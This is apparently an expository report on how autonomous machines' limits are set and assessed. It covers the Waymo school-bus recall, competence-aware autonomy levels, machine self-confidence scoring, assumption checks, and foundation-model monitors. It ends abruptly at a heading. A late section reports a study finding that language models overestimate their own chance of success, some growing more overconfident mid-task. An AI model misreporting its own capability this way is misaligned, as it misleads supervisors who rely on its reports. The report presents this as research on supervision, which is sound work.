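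An engineer reviewing a change to traffic prediction would have had no obvious reason to think about stop arms, and the feature for making way had not caused this kind of trouble before. The failure came from combining that old feature with a new prediction method, so a review of either one alone could easily have missed it.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in these events. Between November 5 and 17, the company installed software that makes a car stay stopped for a school bus even if it seems to be in the way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. By the time it decided on a formal recall in December, all 3,067 affected vehicles had the new software.

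Five of the 19 violations that Austin's school district had counted came after a November 5 letter in which Waymo described its software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of the cars involved may still have been running the old software, because the installation took until November 17. The delay cannot explain an incident on January 12, 2026, which the National Transportation Safety Board investigated.

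According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. It asked a remote worker in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. Stopping and asking for help was what a supervisor would want, but the worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus.

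In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, but a violation may not lead to a citation. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency wants to identify what caused the later incidents. It is still unclear how many of these incidents came from the August fault and how many involved something else, as the January 12 incident did.

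A written limit could have prevented the violations in Austin while engineers looked for the cause. The school district asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus hours, but the company refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo said its cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week. During those hours in Austin, the limit would also have prevented the safe encounters and every trip that never came near a bus.

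### A list of impossible projects

AI agents, programs that carry out long computer tasks on their own, have improved so quickly that a list of their failures can become useless within a year. The Remote Labor Index tests them on freelance projects that clients paid for. An agent succeeds if people judge its work at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

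If a company with 1,000 such projects had correctly listed every project the best agent would fail in October 2025, the list would have had 975 entries. Claude Fable 5.2 would complete 413 of the 1,000 projects. At most 25 of those were not on the list, so at least 388 entries, or about 40%, would now be wrong. If the company still followed the list, it would give the new agent at most 25 of the 413 projects it could do.

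The list would also miss very few failures, because it leaves out only 25 projects. But it would prevent failures by ruling out most uses of agents, so it would be hardly more useful than a complete ban.

A more recent list would not be much safer to reuse. Anthropic's comparison gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of about 21%, so a perfect list for that model would have about 790 entries. At least 203 of them, roughly a quarter, would be wrong for Claude Fable 5.2.

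A higher score can also hide new failures. Suppose Claude Fable 5.2 failed on 10 of the 25 projects that the 2025 agent could do. Its score would be the same if it completed 10 more of the others, but the company would give it the 10 failed projects without a warning because they aren't on the list. To find these failures, the company would have to retest the 25 projects as well as the listed ones.

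### Limits that change with experience

People can revise a written limit quickly once they know what to write. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed but did not stop. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded that day by narrowing its cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which they may operate. It excluded faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high, and was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report in May.

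But someone had to notice that failure and choose the new limit, and needless refusals are much harder to notice. In *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) propose that the machine start with limits set by people and revise them using the help it receives as it works. Their system has four levels of autonomy.

| Level | How the machine acts | What it can learn from people |
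|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | A person performs the action | Nothing about whether it may act |
| 1: verified | It asks for approval before acting | Approval or disapproval |
| 2: supervised | It acts while a person watches | Whether the person takes over |
| 3: unsupervised | It acts alone | Nothing |

Before the machine starts work, people decide which levels of autonomy it may use for each action in each situation. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022), the fullest account of the method, separates fixed limits from tentative ones. A law against self-driving in a school zone sets a fixed limit, while a rule that the car must ask before edging out from behind an obstacle may be tentative, so the car can later earn permission to do it alone. Basich and colleagues advise stricter starting limits where a failure would have serious consequences. The drone's owner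 might therefore require approval for any flight close to a live wire and allow unsupervised flight elsewhere.

Within these limits, the machine looks for the plan with the lowest expected cost. The total includes the cost of the action, the cost of using a particular level, such as time spent waiting for an answer, and the cost to the person who helps. Suppose a flight costs 1, a request for approval costs 2, and sending a crew costs 20. If the supervisor approves with probability p, and the company sends a crew after every refusal, the expected cost of asking is:

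2 + p × 1 + (1 − p) × 20 = 22 − 19p

Asking has a lower expected cost than sending a crew immediately if p, the probability that the supervisor approves, is above about 11%. The drone estimates p from the supervisor's earlier answers. If the supervisor has approved 18 of 20 similar requests, a simple estimate is 90%, and the expected cost of asking is 4.9. Each new answer changes the estimate, and the drone can then replan.

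If the supervisor nearly always approves, the request itself may be a waste of time. The system therefore sometimes tries a neighboring level, and it is more likely to choose a cheap one. The probability of choosing level l is:

P(l) = e^(−q(l)) / Σ e^(−q(k))

Here q(l) is the expected cost of level l, and the sum runs over the neighboring levels. If two neighbors had expected costs of 2 and 3, the system would choose the one with the lower cost 73% of the time.

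When the current limits forbid the chosen level, the system must first ask a person to change them. Basich and colleagues call this *gated exploration*. In one of their examples, a car finds that people very rarely override it when it overtakes in daylight, with a clear view and little traffic. It then asks for permission to overtake unsupervised in those conditions. If the person agrees, the limits change only for those conditions.

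The researchers proved that the system will eventually use the most efficient level in every situation if people's feedback follows a stable pattern, every situation keeps coming up, and people are willing to permit each step from the starting level to that one.

In a simulated test of the method, a delivery robot had to cross streets and open doors on a campus. At first, it could only ask for approval or leave these obstacles to a person. The next table shows how it divided its actions between the levels when it repeated the same delivery.

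| Level of autonomy | At the start | Run 25 | Run 100 | Run 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |
| Supervised | None | 50.0% | None | None |
| Verified | 45.8% | 12.5% | None | None |
| No autonomy | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |

By run 150, after about 275 responses from the simulated person, the robot was using the best level in almost every situation it could still meet on its route. When the deliveries varied, it needed about 375 responses and 450 runs to reach nearly the same result for the whole campus. In another simulation, a car learning to pass an obstacle in its lane used the best level in almost 90% of situations after fewer than 60 responses.

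The car had rarely or never met the remaining 10%. This is less worrying than a gap in a list of failures, because the starting limits still apply there. Before entering the oncoming lane, the car would have to ask permission or let a person drive. Once in that lane, where stopping to wait for an answer would be unsafe, it could drive itself only while a person watched and was ready to take over. A system like this is cautious in unfamiliar situations as long as people set cautious starting limits.

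### What the system learns from people

Basich and colleagues define a system's competence as the level of autonomy with the lowest expected cost, given how its human supervisor actually responds. By this definition, a drone that flies well still has low competence if a nervous supervisor keeps refusing its requests. The researchers acknowledge that the system is only as competent as the person in charge believes it to be.

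They see an advantage in this because a robot that may be unable to detect black ice can still follow a limit set by a person who knows about the ice. The drone could likewise learn to stay on the ground when its supervisor suspects salt on the lens, even though the drone cannot detect salt.

The disadvantage is that the method relies on people to stop the machine from attempting anything it cannot do. If the supervisor is too trusting and approves every flight, the drone will record a 100% approval rate and request permission to fly unsupervised, even if a tenth of its photographs are unusable. The company can reduce this risk by also recording whether each mission met the standard.

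People may also take control for reasons unrelated to safety. Basich and colleagues describe a car safely waiting for oncoming traffic to pass. If cars queue behind it, the person inside may feel pressured to take over and go. The system would record an override and could learn to hand over control in a situation it was handling well.

### Finding a missing feature

Sometimes people's answers make sense, but the machine lacks the information it needs to detect the pattern. For example, a robot might be able to push doors open but not pull them. If its model of the building does not distinguish push doors from pull doors, a person who approves only the push doors will appear to answer at random, and the robot will keep asking for help at every door.

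*Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that uses this apparent randomness to find out what is missing. The system looks for a situation in which it still cannot predict people's responses after at least 30 attempts. It then checks the information it receives but doesn't use in planning, and picks the feature that correlates best with the responses. It trains a new predictor with that feature on three quarters of its records and tests it on the rest. If the predictions improve by a set amount and no other situation becomes unpredictable, the system adds the feature permanently.

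Suppose the drone asks 40 times for permission to photograph pylons near the coast, and the supervisor approves 21 of the requests. The drone's planner uses wind speed but not wind direction, although the weather service supplies both. The supervisor approved 19 of 20 requests when the wind blew from the land, but only 2 of 20 when it blew from the sea and could leave salt on the lens. Adding wind direction raises the number of answers the drone can predict correctly from at most 21 to 37, even if it has no information about salt.

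In the campus simulation, the robot initially tracked how busy a crosswalk was and whether a door was open. The simulated person also considered visibility at the crosswalk, the size of the door and whether it had to be pushed or pulled. The simulation included misleading clues too, such as a building where the color of a door always corresponded to its size. When the deliveries varied, the system found the features that mattered and used the best level of autonomy almost everywhere. A version that could not add features improved by only a few percentage points across the campus.

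When the robot made the same delivery every time, it never learned that visibility mattered, because its route included only one crosswalk. A drone that always visited the same pylon in similar weather would have the same difficulty. The system also cannot add information it does not receive, so if none of the drone's data were related to salt, the supervisor's refusals would still look random.

Limits learned from one supervisor may be wrong for the next, so a change of staff can also make them out of date, even if the machine stays the same. In *Competence-Aware Systems*, Basich and colleagues report preliminary data from two safety drivers in a real prototype car. They measured how strongly three kinds of override correlated with 11 features of the situation. For one driver, no correlation was stronger than 0.4. The other driver's strongest was 0.55, and it involved a feature that mattered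 much less to the first.

### The cost of asking

Basich and colleagues argue that their method creates no extra work, because the machine learns from help that people would have to give anyway. The amount of help also seems manageable. At two minutes each, the 275 responses in the first campus test would take about nine hours, mostly near the beginning. But a real supervisor may have to stop other work to answer. The researchers also acknowledge that people can become tired after repeatedly taking control, or frustrated if the machine keeps switching between levels. Their model accounts for this only roughly, through a penalty that depends on the level the machine used just before.

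A supervisor's answers can get worse as requests for help become rarer. Frizell and Weir point out that an operator who seldom needs to step in loses practice, and that the situations an automated system can't handle tend to be complicated. The operator may also have to take over at short notice without having followed events. This is a problem for a competence-aware system because every improvement leaves the supervisor with fewer and harder questions.

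A wrong answer can also do lasting damage if the machine learns from it. In the January school-bus incident, the remote worker's "No" affected one car at one bus. A system that treated such answers as reliable evidence could become more likely to pass the next bus. Basich and colleagues allow for occasional mistakes, but assume that people mostly answer consistently and understand what the machine can do.

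In more recent research, the machine tries to predict whether help will be useful before asking for it. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes a robot that explores partly unknown surroundings and estimates how much progress it would make alone and with help, taking the operator's expertise into account. The robot learns from existing records, so people do not have to answer extra questions while it trains. If the robot or its operators later changed, estimates based on those records could be wrong.

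*From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) separates a person's decision about a proposed action from what happens when the machine carries it out. The decision can depend on how much attention the person has available. If attention is low, for example, the person may ignore a suggestion and the machine may switch to a fallback. This could make revisions easier. If the drone got a new supervisor, engineers could change the part that predicts approval without changing the model of its flight. However, the framework assumes that the machine can observe how attentive the person is, and designers must still find out how people make these decisions.

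### Starting again after an update

A system that has learned a lot can be slow to respond when the machine changes. Suppose the supervisor has watched 200 flights near one type of pylon without taking over, and an update then makes the drone fail there every time. After 10 overrides in a row, the override rate would still be only about 5% (10 of 210 flights). Giving recent flights more weight would help, but it would also make the estimate less stable when nothing had changed.

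If the drone has already moved to unsupervised flight, there may be no overrides. In the simulation of a car passing an obstacle, the system eventually used only unsupervised actions and stopped receiving information from people. If an update had then caused a new failure, the system would not have changed its limits. Basich and colleagues assume that the machine's abilities stay the same, and they leave it to future work to make relearning faster after a change. A machine that recalculated its confidence for each task could respond sooner, provided that engineers had updated the model it used for the calculation.

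The simplest precaution is to return the drone to supervised flight after every update. If it completed 300 flights in one situation without a failure, the company could be about 95% confident that its failure rate there was below 1%. To be as confident that the rate was below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 flights without a failure. Waymo's fleet meets thousands of school buses a week, so it could reach that number fairly quickly if someone checked each encounter. A company with one drone and monthly software releases would not finish testing one version before the next arrived.

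## Can the machine calculate its confidence instead?

Experts have to revise a written list whenever the machine, its job or its surroundings change. Israelsen and Ahmed explain that the designers of Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC) wanted to spare experts most of that work by having the machine calculate its confidence from information it already has from planning its task. If the forecast changes an hour before takeoff, the inspection drone can recalculate its confidence.

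Kuter and Miller made an early attempt in 2015 which, according to Cao and colleagues, measured how well a system could foresee events that threatened its plan and change the plan to avoid them. By this measure, a drone with three emergency landing places would have higher confidence than a drone with one. In 2016, Sweet, Ahmed, Kuter and Miller proposed measuring the chance of success, the robustness of the plan, and the quality of the machine's knowledge about its own knowledge. The chance of success alone is not enough because two drones can both calculate 95%, one from a wind reading taken a minute ago and the other from yesterday's forecast. Israelsen and colleagues point out that neither project defined formal indicators or standards for the separate sources of doubt, as FaMSeC does.

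### Planning when luck plays a part

FaMSeC works best with machines that plan using a *Markov decision process*, a mathematical description of a task in which chance affects the results. It has four main parts. The *states* are the conditions the machine can be in, such as the drone's position, its remaining battery and the joints it has photographed. The *actions* are what it can do next, such as fly to another crossarm or go home. The *transition model* gives the probability of each result of an action. For example, flying to the next crossarm in today's wind might use 2% of the battery seven times in ten and 3% otherwise. The *rewards* are scores for how good or bad the designers consider each result, perhaps 10 for a sharp photograph and −1,000 for a crash.

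"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the drone got there. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state, and a planning program called a *solver* searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Large tasks have too many states to examine them all, so solvers usually find only an approximation of the best policy.

FaMSeC asks a separate question about each stage of this process. The table applies its five factors to the drone.

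| Factor | Question | Is there a method? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | If the drone follows its plan, how will the results compare with the minimum the company accepts? | Yes |
| Solver quality | Is the plan about as good as one from a better planning program? | Yes |
| Model quality | Do the wind and battery behave as the model predicts? | Statistical tests exist for some models |
| Alignment with the user's intent | Do the states and rewards describe the job the company wants done? | Only for parts of the question |
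| Past experience | What do earlier missions, including those of other drones, suggest about this one? | Only proposals |

Israelsen and colleagues worked out how to calculate the last two of the five factors, which apply once the machine has a model and only has to plan with it and act. The other three concern the model itself. To calculate the last two, the researchers assume that the model is right and matches what the user wants.

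### From simulated flights to a score

A solver already calculates an average total reward, but Israelsen and colleagues reject reporting it as the machine's confidence because an average hides how much the results vary. Reward values are also partly arbitrary. Doubling every reward would double the figure the drone's supervisor sees without changing what the drone does.

Instead, the machine simulates its plan many times and compares each result with a minimum that a person has set. Let z be the result of one simulated run and z* the minimum. U is the average amount by which runs exceed the minimum, counting zero for runs that fall short. L is the average shortfall, counting zero for runs that meet the minimum. The ratio U/L can be anything from zero to infinity, so the researchers convert it into a score between −1 and 1. In the simplest version, this is:

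score = (U − L) / (U + L)

Suppose the drone has to land with at least 20% of its battery left, and it simulates five flights.

| Simulated flight | Battery on landing | Amount above 20% | Amount below 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 15 | 0 |
| 2 | 30% | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 28% | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 24% | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 8% | 0 | 12 |
| Average | 25% | U = 7.4 | L = 2.4 |

The ratio is about 3.1 and the score is 5.0/9.8, or 0.51. If the company raised the minimum to 25%, U and L would both be 3.6 and the score would drop to 0 for the same flights.

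The score is 0 when the minimum is 25% because the average result is also 25%. U minus L always equals the average result minus the minimum, so the score is positive whenever the average beats the minimum, however often the drone falls short. Israelsen and colleagues describe a task equally likely to end at 25 or −5, with a minimum of 0. The ratio is 5 and the score is 2/3, even though half of all attempts fall short.

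They acknowledge that very different plans can get the same score. The next table uses two invented plans for the drone to show how different they can be. The last column uses a variant called the *Omega ratio*, which counts how many runs meet the minimum, regardless of margin.

| Simulated results | Flights that meet the 20% minimum | Score from margins | Score from counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of flights land with 22% battery, 10% with 14% | 90% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
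| 10% of flights land with 74% battery, 90% with 18% | 10% | 0.5 | −0.8 |

A supervisor who saw only the score from margins would think the two plans were equally good. Israelsen and colleagues recommend counts when a task either succeeds or fails, and margins when it matters how far a result is from the minimum. The company's standard for the drone is pass or fail, so the company should use counts. A score from counts also converts directly into a probability. For example, a score of 0.8 means 90% of the simulated flights succeeded.

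### The delivery truck

Israelsen and colleagues tested both factors on the imaginary truck that has to deliver doughnuts without being caught by a motorcycle gang. In their basic version, the truck gains 1,000 points for reaching its destination, but loses 100 for each step on the road and 1,000 if the gang catches it. To meet a minimum score of zero, it has to arrive within ten steps without being caught.

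In one set of 10,000 simulated runs, the gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck got through, so the score was negative. The truck was using the best possible policy, so the task itself was too hard. The researchers then compared three road networks. The score was −1 in a network where the truck could not avoid capture, higher in one with a few ways out, and higher still in one with several escape routes.

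A low score can also come from bad planning. When the researchers stopped the solver before it finished working out a policy for the easiest network, every simulated run ended below zero and the score fell to −1. The supervisor would see the same score as for the impossible network, but here the remedy is to give the solver more time instead of canceling the delivery.

Solver quality separates these two cases by comparing the machine's solver with a *trusted solver*, which uses more time or computing power than the machine has. The comparison looks at the whole spread of rewards each solver earns, including how much the two spreads overlap, which has the higher average, and how large the difference is relative to the rewards seen across many tasks. The score runs from 0 to 2. A score of 1 means the two solvers do equally well, and a lower score means the machine's solver does worse.

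The machine can't run the trusted solver during a mission; if it could, it would use that solver to plan. Engineers instead run the solver on many practice tasks beforehand and train another program to predict how well the solver would do on a new task. For the truck, Israelsen and colleagues trained two neural networks on 341 randomly generated road networks. One predicted the trusted solver's average reward, and the other predicted how much its rewards would vary.

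They also compared solvers directly, varying how many steps ahead each one looked. On a network of 13 intersections, the trusted solver looked nine steps ahead. Solvers that looked six to ten steps ahead did about as well, but those that looked only one to three did much worse. On a network of 45 intersections, the trusted solver looked 25 steps ahead, and only those that looked 22 or 28 steps ahead matched it. Solvers that looked seven or ten steps ahead did badly, although similar ones had done well on the small network. A company that had tested its truck only in a small town could therefore use this factor to learn that the truck was not ready for a city.

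Planning further ahead did not always help. On the large network, a solver that planned only one step ahead scored 0.83, better than those that planned 4 to 19 steps ahead. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the solvers that planned moderately far ahead detected enough danger to wait, which lost them points.

The score the machine calculates also depends on which other tasks the engineers include, because the range of rewards across all tasks determines the score's scale. In an artificial example, the same pair of solvers gave a score of 0.667 when that range was 5, and 0.002 when it was 0.05.

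### An aircraft in the wind

The truck's minimum is set in reward points, which is awkward for a supervisor who probably thinks in terms of time and safety. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of outcome assessment that avoids this by ranking the possible results of one aspect of the mission, such as the number of places visited, from worst to best. The supervisor picks the lowest acceptable rank, and the machine compares the simulated results with it. A result that exactly meets the minimum counts as one step above it, because otherwise it would add nothing to the score.

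The researchers simulated a small fixed-wing aircraft that had 60 seconds to visit as many of six targets as it could. It planned using a neural network trained on 40,000 one-minute simulated flights with random control movements. To assess the aircraft's competence, they simulated 25 missions in calm air and 25 in a wind of about 7 meters per second. The table shows the average results and the confidence the aircraft would report.

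| Supervisor's question | Calm: average result | Calm: confidence | Windy: average result | Windy: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will it finish with at least 40% battery? | 52% | Very good | 27% | Very bad |
| Will it reach a target within 20 seconds? | 17 seconds | Very good | 16 seconds | Very good |
| Will it visit at least three targets? | 3 targets | Very good | 2.5 targets | Fair |
| Will it visit at least four targets? | 3 targets | Very bad | 2.5 targets | Very bad |

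The answers would help a supervisor because they show what the wind affects, which a single overall score would hide. A supervisor who needs one quick look at the nearest target can launch in either condition, but one who needs three targets should wait for calm air.

The verbal ratings are less dependable because a person still has to decide what the words mean. In calm air, the final battery level had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. If the levels followed a bell curve, about three in ten missions would finish with less than 40%, and the score would be about 0.6. In the 2025 study, any score above 0.5 is "very good", which is supposed to mean high certainty of success. On Conlon and colleagues' 2022 scale, 0.6 is only "good".

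Twenty-five simulated missions are also too few to reveal rare failures. If a mission has a 4% chance of failing, there is a 36% chance that all 25 will succeed and the machine will report complete confidence. More simulations would help, but a laptop already needed about 47 seconds to run 25. That is fine before takeoff but slow for a fixed-wing aircraft in flight, which can't stop in midair while the simulations run.

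The study also did not test whether the reports were accurate for a real aircraft. Its results show that the scores respond sensibly to the simulated wind.

### What is left for the experts to do

Calculation removes one of the main problems with a written list, which is that experts have to anticipate how conditions combine. A simulation that includes the effects of cold on the battery and headwind on flight time will predict that the two together leave the drone short of power. The drone also only has to simulate the combination it faces today rather than every possible one.

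People still have to build the model, though. An engineer has to know that cold weakens a battery, measure how much, and put that into the transition model. People also choose the rewards, the trusted solver and the minimum acceptable result. Israelsen and colleagues say it could be a major undertaking to make sure the people who set these standards know enough to set them objectively.

A hazard that is missing from the model cannot lower the score. Suppose 980 of the drone's 1,000 simulated flights succeed, which gives a score of 0.96 from counts. If the lens has salt on it, almost no real flight will succeed. But if the model doesn't include salt, the score will still be 0.96, and a million more simulations would not change it. The experts' list can also omit salt, but an inspector can check the list for it without understanding a simulation.

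Mistakes in a model can also spread further than mistakes in a list. If the battery model is 10% too optimistic, every score that depends on the battery will be too high, while a wrong wind limit on an expert's list affects only that entry.

FaMSeC also takes for granted that the machine perceives its surroundings well enough, which is a large assumption for a drone that has to see thin wires against snow. Cao and colleagues describe separate work on this problem. Daftry and colleagues trained a model to predict how likely a robot's camera images were to make the robot fail, and Kuhn and colleagues used records of earlier drives to predict when a person would have to take over from a self-driving car. These predictors learn from past failures, so they have little information about situations that have not occurred before.

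The model-quality factor could catch some missing hazards once the machine starts work. Gautam and colleagues describe how a machine could diagnose problems from its own records. If the results of its actions differ from what the transition model predicts, the model is wrong. If they match but the machine keeps failing at the task, the rewards probably don't reflect what people want. The drone could detect in this way that its battery drains faster than expected. Salt would be harder to diagnose if the model did not include image quality, because every flight would go as predicted and the drone's failures would be wrongly attributed to its rewards.

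### Checking the machine's predictions

The *Brier score* measures how accurate a machine's confidence is. Before each task, the machine gives a probability of success. A success then counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The Brier score is the average of the squared differences between the probabilities and the results, so lower is better and 0 is perfect.

The table compares three ways of predicting the results of the 10,000 missions in the running example. The experts' list covers 900 of these missions, including 300 of the 400 that would fail.

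| Predicted chance of success | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 100% for every mission | 0.0400 |
| 96% for every mission | 0.0384 |
| 67% for the 900 listed missions and 99% for the rest | 0.0299 |

Because failures are rare, a drone that always reports complete confidence gets only a slightly worse Brier score than one that always reports the correct average success rate. Both scores look excellent beside the 0.25 of a drone that succeeds half the time and always reports 50%. Engineers should therefore compare predictions for the same set of missions. On these missions, using the experts' list gives a Brier score 22% lower than always reporting the average. A new calculation would have to score below 0.0299 to be more informative than the list.

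The Brier score measures only one aspect of a good warning. The Competency-Aware Machine Learning program of the US defense research agency DARPA asked its researchers to measure four, as Israelsen and colleagues report:

- *Coverage*: does the assessment include everything that affects the machine's competence?
- *Correctness*: does it get the effect of each influence right?
- *Fidelity*: does it predict the level of competence accurately?
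- *Reliability*: does the machine keep performing at the level it reported?

The Brier score measures fidelity, not coverage, so a drone with no salt in its model could still have an excellent score if the company tested it only inland. Engineers cannot measure coverage with the machine's own simulations, because these include only the influences somebody put in. They need real missions in varied conditions, or a separate team that looks for influences the designers missed.

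Israelsen and colleagues compare a machine that relies on a bad model to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know little about a subject overestimate their ability because they don't know enough to see their mistakes. FaMSeC offers some protection, since low confidence in the model or solver is a reason to doubt a high outcome score. But the protection is weak while three of the five factors lack a complete method, including the one that would check whether the model is missing something.

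### Listing assumptions instead of failures

*Assumption-alignment tracking* handles missing hazards differently, by having the machine check whether the assumptions behind its own software hold. *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (Gautam, Whiting and colleagues, 2022) introduced it with the simulated maze robot and its 15 conditions.

Nobody assigns a confidence value to a broken assumption. The robot starts with an estimate of how long the trip should take if everything is normal, allowing 4 seconds for each turn plus 1.2 times the driving time at full speed. For a route with six straight segments and a total length of 300 meters, a robot with a top speed of 10 meters per second would expect to take 60 seconds:

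4 × 6 + 1.2 × 300/10 = 60

The robot then searches its records for the 15 moments when the pattern of broken assumptions was most like the current one. If the trips in those records took 1.5 times as long as planned, it predicts 90 seconds for a trip planned to take 60. It makes a separate prediction from each record and gives closer matches more weight. If predictions of arriving within the time limit carry 80% of the weight, the robot reports an 80% chance of success.

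Gautam and colleagues ran 41 simulations in each of four mazes, with faults of varying severity. The more assumptions were broken, the longer the robot took, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. They then used the records from two mazes to predict success in the other two. The assumption checks could distinguish likely successes from likely failures near the start of a run, before the robot's speed and progress were very informative. Combining the checks with speed and progress gave the best predictions.

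This method has an advantage over a list of failures because many different hazards can break the same assumption. The drone's designers might never think of salt, insects or a greasy thumbprint, but any of these would violate the assumption that the camera takes sharp pictures. Gautam and colleagues also found that a problem with a sensor or motor tends to show up in the output of the software that depends on it, so checking that output can reveal a problem whose cause nobody listed.

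The experiment did not test this advantage. The researchers created every problem by altering the camera or the wheels, which the robot had checks for, and the training runs included the same kinds of problem as the test runs. A stronger test would introduce a hazard that none of the designers knew about.

The checks also take a lot of work. The software that drove the maze robot had 1,100 lines of code, while the software that assessed it had more than 2,700. Designers may need fewer checks, since the sensor checks alone predicted success nearly as well as the full set. Israelsen and colleagues are more skeptical. They argue that a sophisticated machine relies on so many assumptions that checking them all could take more computing than the task itself. Designers also can't know in advance which assumptions will matter.

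In later work, *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023) add an estimate of whether the robot's prediction is correct, which helps in situations unlike any in the robot's records. The estimate depends partly on how far the current situation is from its closest matches in the training data. If even the closest match is poor, the supervisor has reason to distrust even a favorable prediction. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2024) also use the assumption checks to explain a robot's behavior.

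### Monitors with general knowledge

Another way to deal with unlisted hazards is to use a *foundation model*, a large model trained on very broad data. Examples include language models and models that interpret both pictures and text. Such a model may identify a kite tangled in a power line as a danger to a drone even if the drone's designers never thought of kites.

These models can be too slow for a machine in motion. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-stage solution. A fast check compares what the robot observes with its records of normal operation. If something looks unusual, a slower language model decides whether the robot should switch to a fallback plan, such as landing. The robot's controller keeps the fallback plans possible while it waits for the answer.

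People still had to write the fallback plans in advance. FORTRESS, a system that Ganai, Sinha and colleagues presented in 2025, removes much of that work. While the robot operates normally, a model that interprets pictures and text identifies safe places to go and lists ways the robot could fail. If a monitor raises an alarm, the system quickly plans a route to one of those places, avoiding the dangers it has identified. The researchers tested it in simulation and on a real quadcopter.

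Such a monitor could supplement the experts' list. In the running example, the list leaves 100 failures among 9,100 accepted missions. Suppose a monitor stops half of those failures and also stops 2% of the 9,000 good missions. The failure rate among the remaining missions would fall from 1.1% to about 0.6%, but the monitor would needlessly refuse 180 missions, or 3.6 for each failure prevented. The list needlessly refuses only two missions for each failure it prevents, but the monitor would catch failures that the experts had missed. These numbers are invented, and a company would have to measure the real ones.

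The monitor has its own failure region, and nobody has a complete list of what is in it. It might flag a harmless stork's nest as a hazard, or miss a wire too thin to show up in the picture. It also cannot warn about anything the machine's sensors don't detect.

### Can a language model predict its own success?

When the machine is itself a language model, the simplest method is to ask it how likely it is to succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut tested this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025). All the models were overconfident, though most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except among Anthropic's Claude models. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed.

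The researchers also let the models choose whether to attempt tasks when failure carried a penalty. The models chose roughly sensibly given their own estimates of success, so their bad decisions came mainly from estimates that were too high. Some models became less overconfident and chose much better after experiencing failures, but others did not improve.

Overconfidence is easy to correct if it is consistent. If a model succeeds on only 60% of the tasks for which it reports a 90% chance of success, a supervisor can read "90%" as 60%. This adjustment doesn't help if the model gives the same estimate for tasks it can do and tasks it can't. If the model becomes more overconfident as it works, the supervisor also needs a different correction for each stage of the task. Stronger models have come out since that study, and each new release could need its own corrections, based on a new record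 of the model's predictions and results.

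## Do reports of a machine's limits improve the supervisor's decisions?

Even an accurate report is useful only if it changes what the supervisor does. In the experiments so far, people usually made better choices when a machine gave them accurate confidence reports, but they also tended to follow reports that were wrong. Most of these experiments used simple simulations, and none tested a list of limits written by experts.

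### Whether to send the truck

Brett Israelsen, one of the developers of FaMSeC, ran the largest of these studies for his 2019 doctoral thesis. He recruited 255 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They looked at maps of road networks and decided whether to send the imaginary delivery truck past the gang that might capture it. One group saw only the maps. The other groups also saw a report on the likely outcome, a report on the quality of the truck's planning, or both.

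McGinley and Ahmed, in *Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making*, describe how participants earned points:

| Decision | Truck would get through | Gang would capture truck |
|---|---|---|
| Send the truck | +1 | −1 |
| Cancel the delivery | −0.25 | −0.25 |

If the truck's chance of getting through is p, sending it earns 2p − 1 points on average. That is more than −0.25 when p is above 37.5%, so participants should have sent the truck even when it was somewhat more likely to fail than to succeed.

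To see what a report could be worth, suppose the truck has a 90% chance of success on half the maps and a 10% chance on the rest. A supervisor who can't tell the two kinds of map apart and always sends the truck will average zero points over 30 maps, while one who sends it only on the good maps will average 8.25.

According to McGinley and Ahmed, either report, or both together, strongly improved people's scores. The reports had a smaller positive effect on trust and almost no effect on how long people took to decide. Israelsen and colleagues add that the group with both reports did significantly better than the other groups. These accounts give no effect sizes. McGinley and Ahmed say each person made 30 decisions, but Israelsen and Ahmed say 40.

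The scoring rule limits how far the result applies to a real machine. Canceling a delivery that would have succeeded left a participant 1.25 points worse off than sending it, while sending a truck that the gang captured left them only 0.75 points worse off than canceling. The rule therefore penalized needless cancellations more than missed failures. For a drone near a live power line, a missed failure would probably be worse than a needless cancellation, and a supervisor would need reports that were accurate about much smaller risks.

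### Sharing control with a robot

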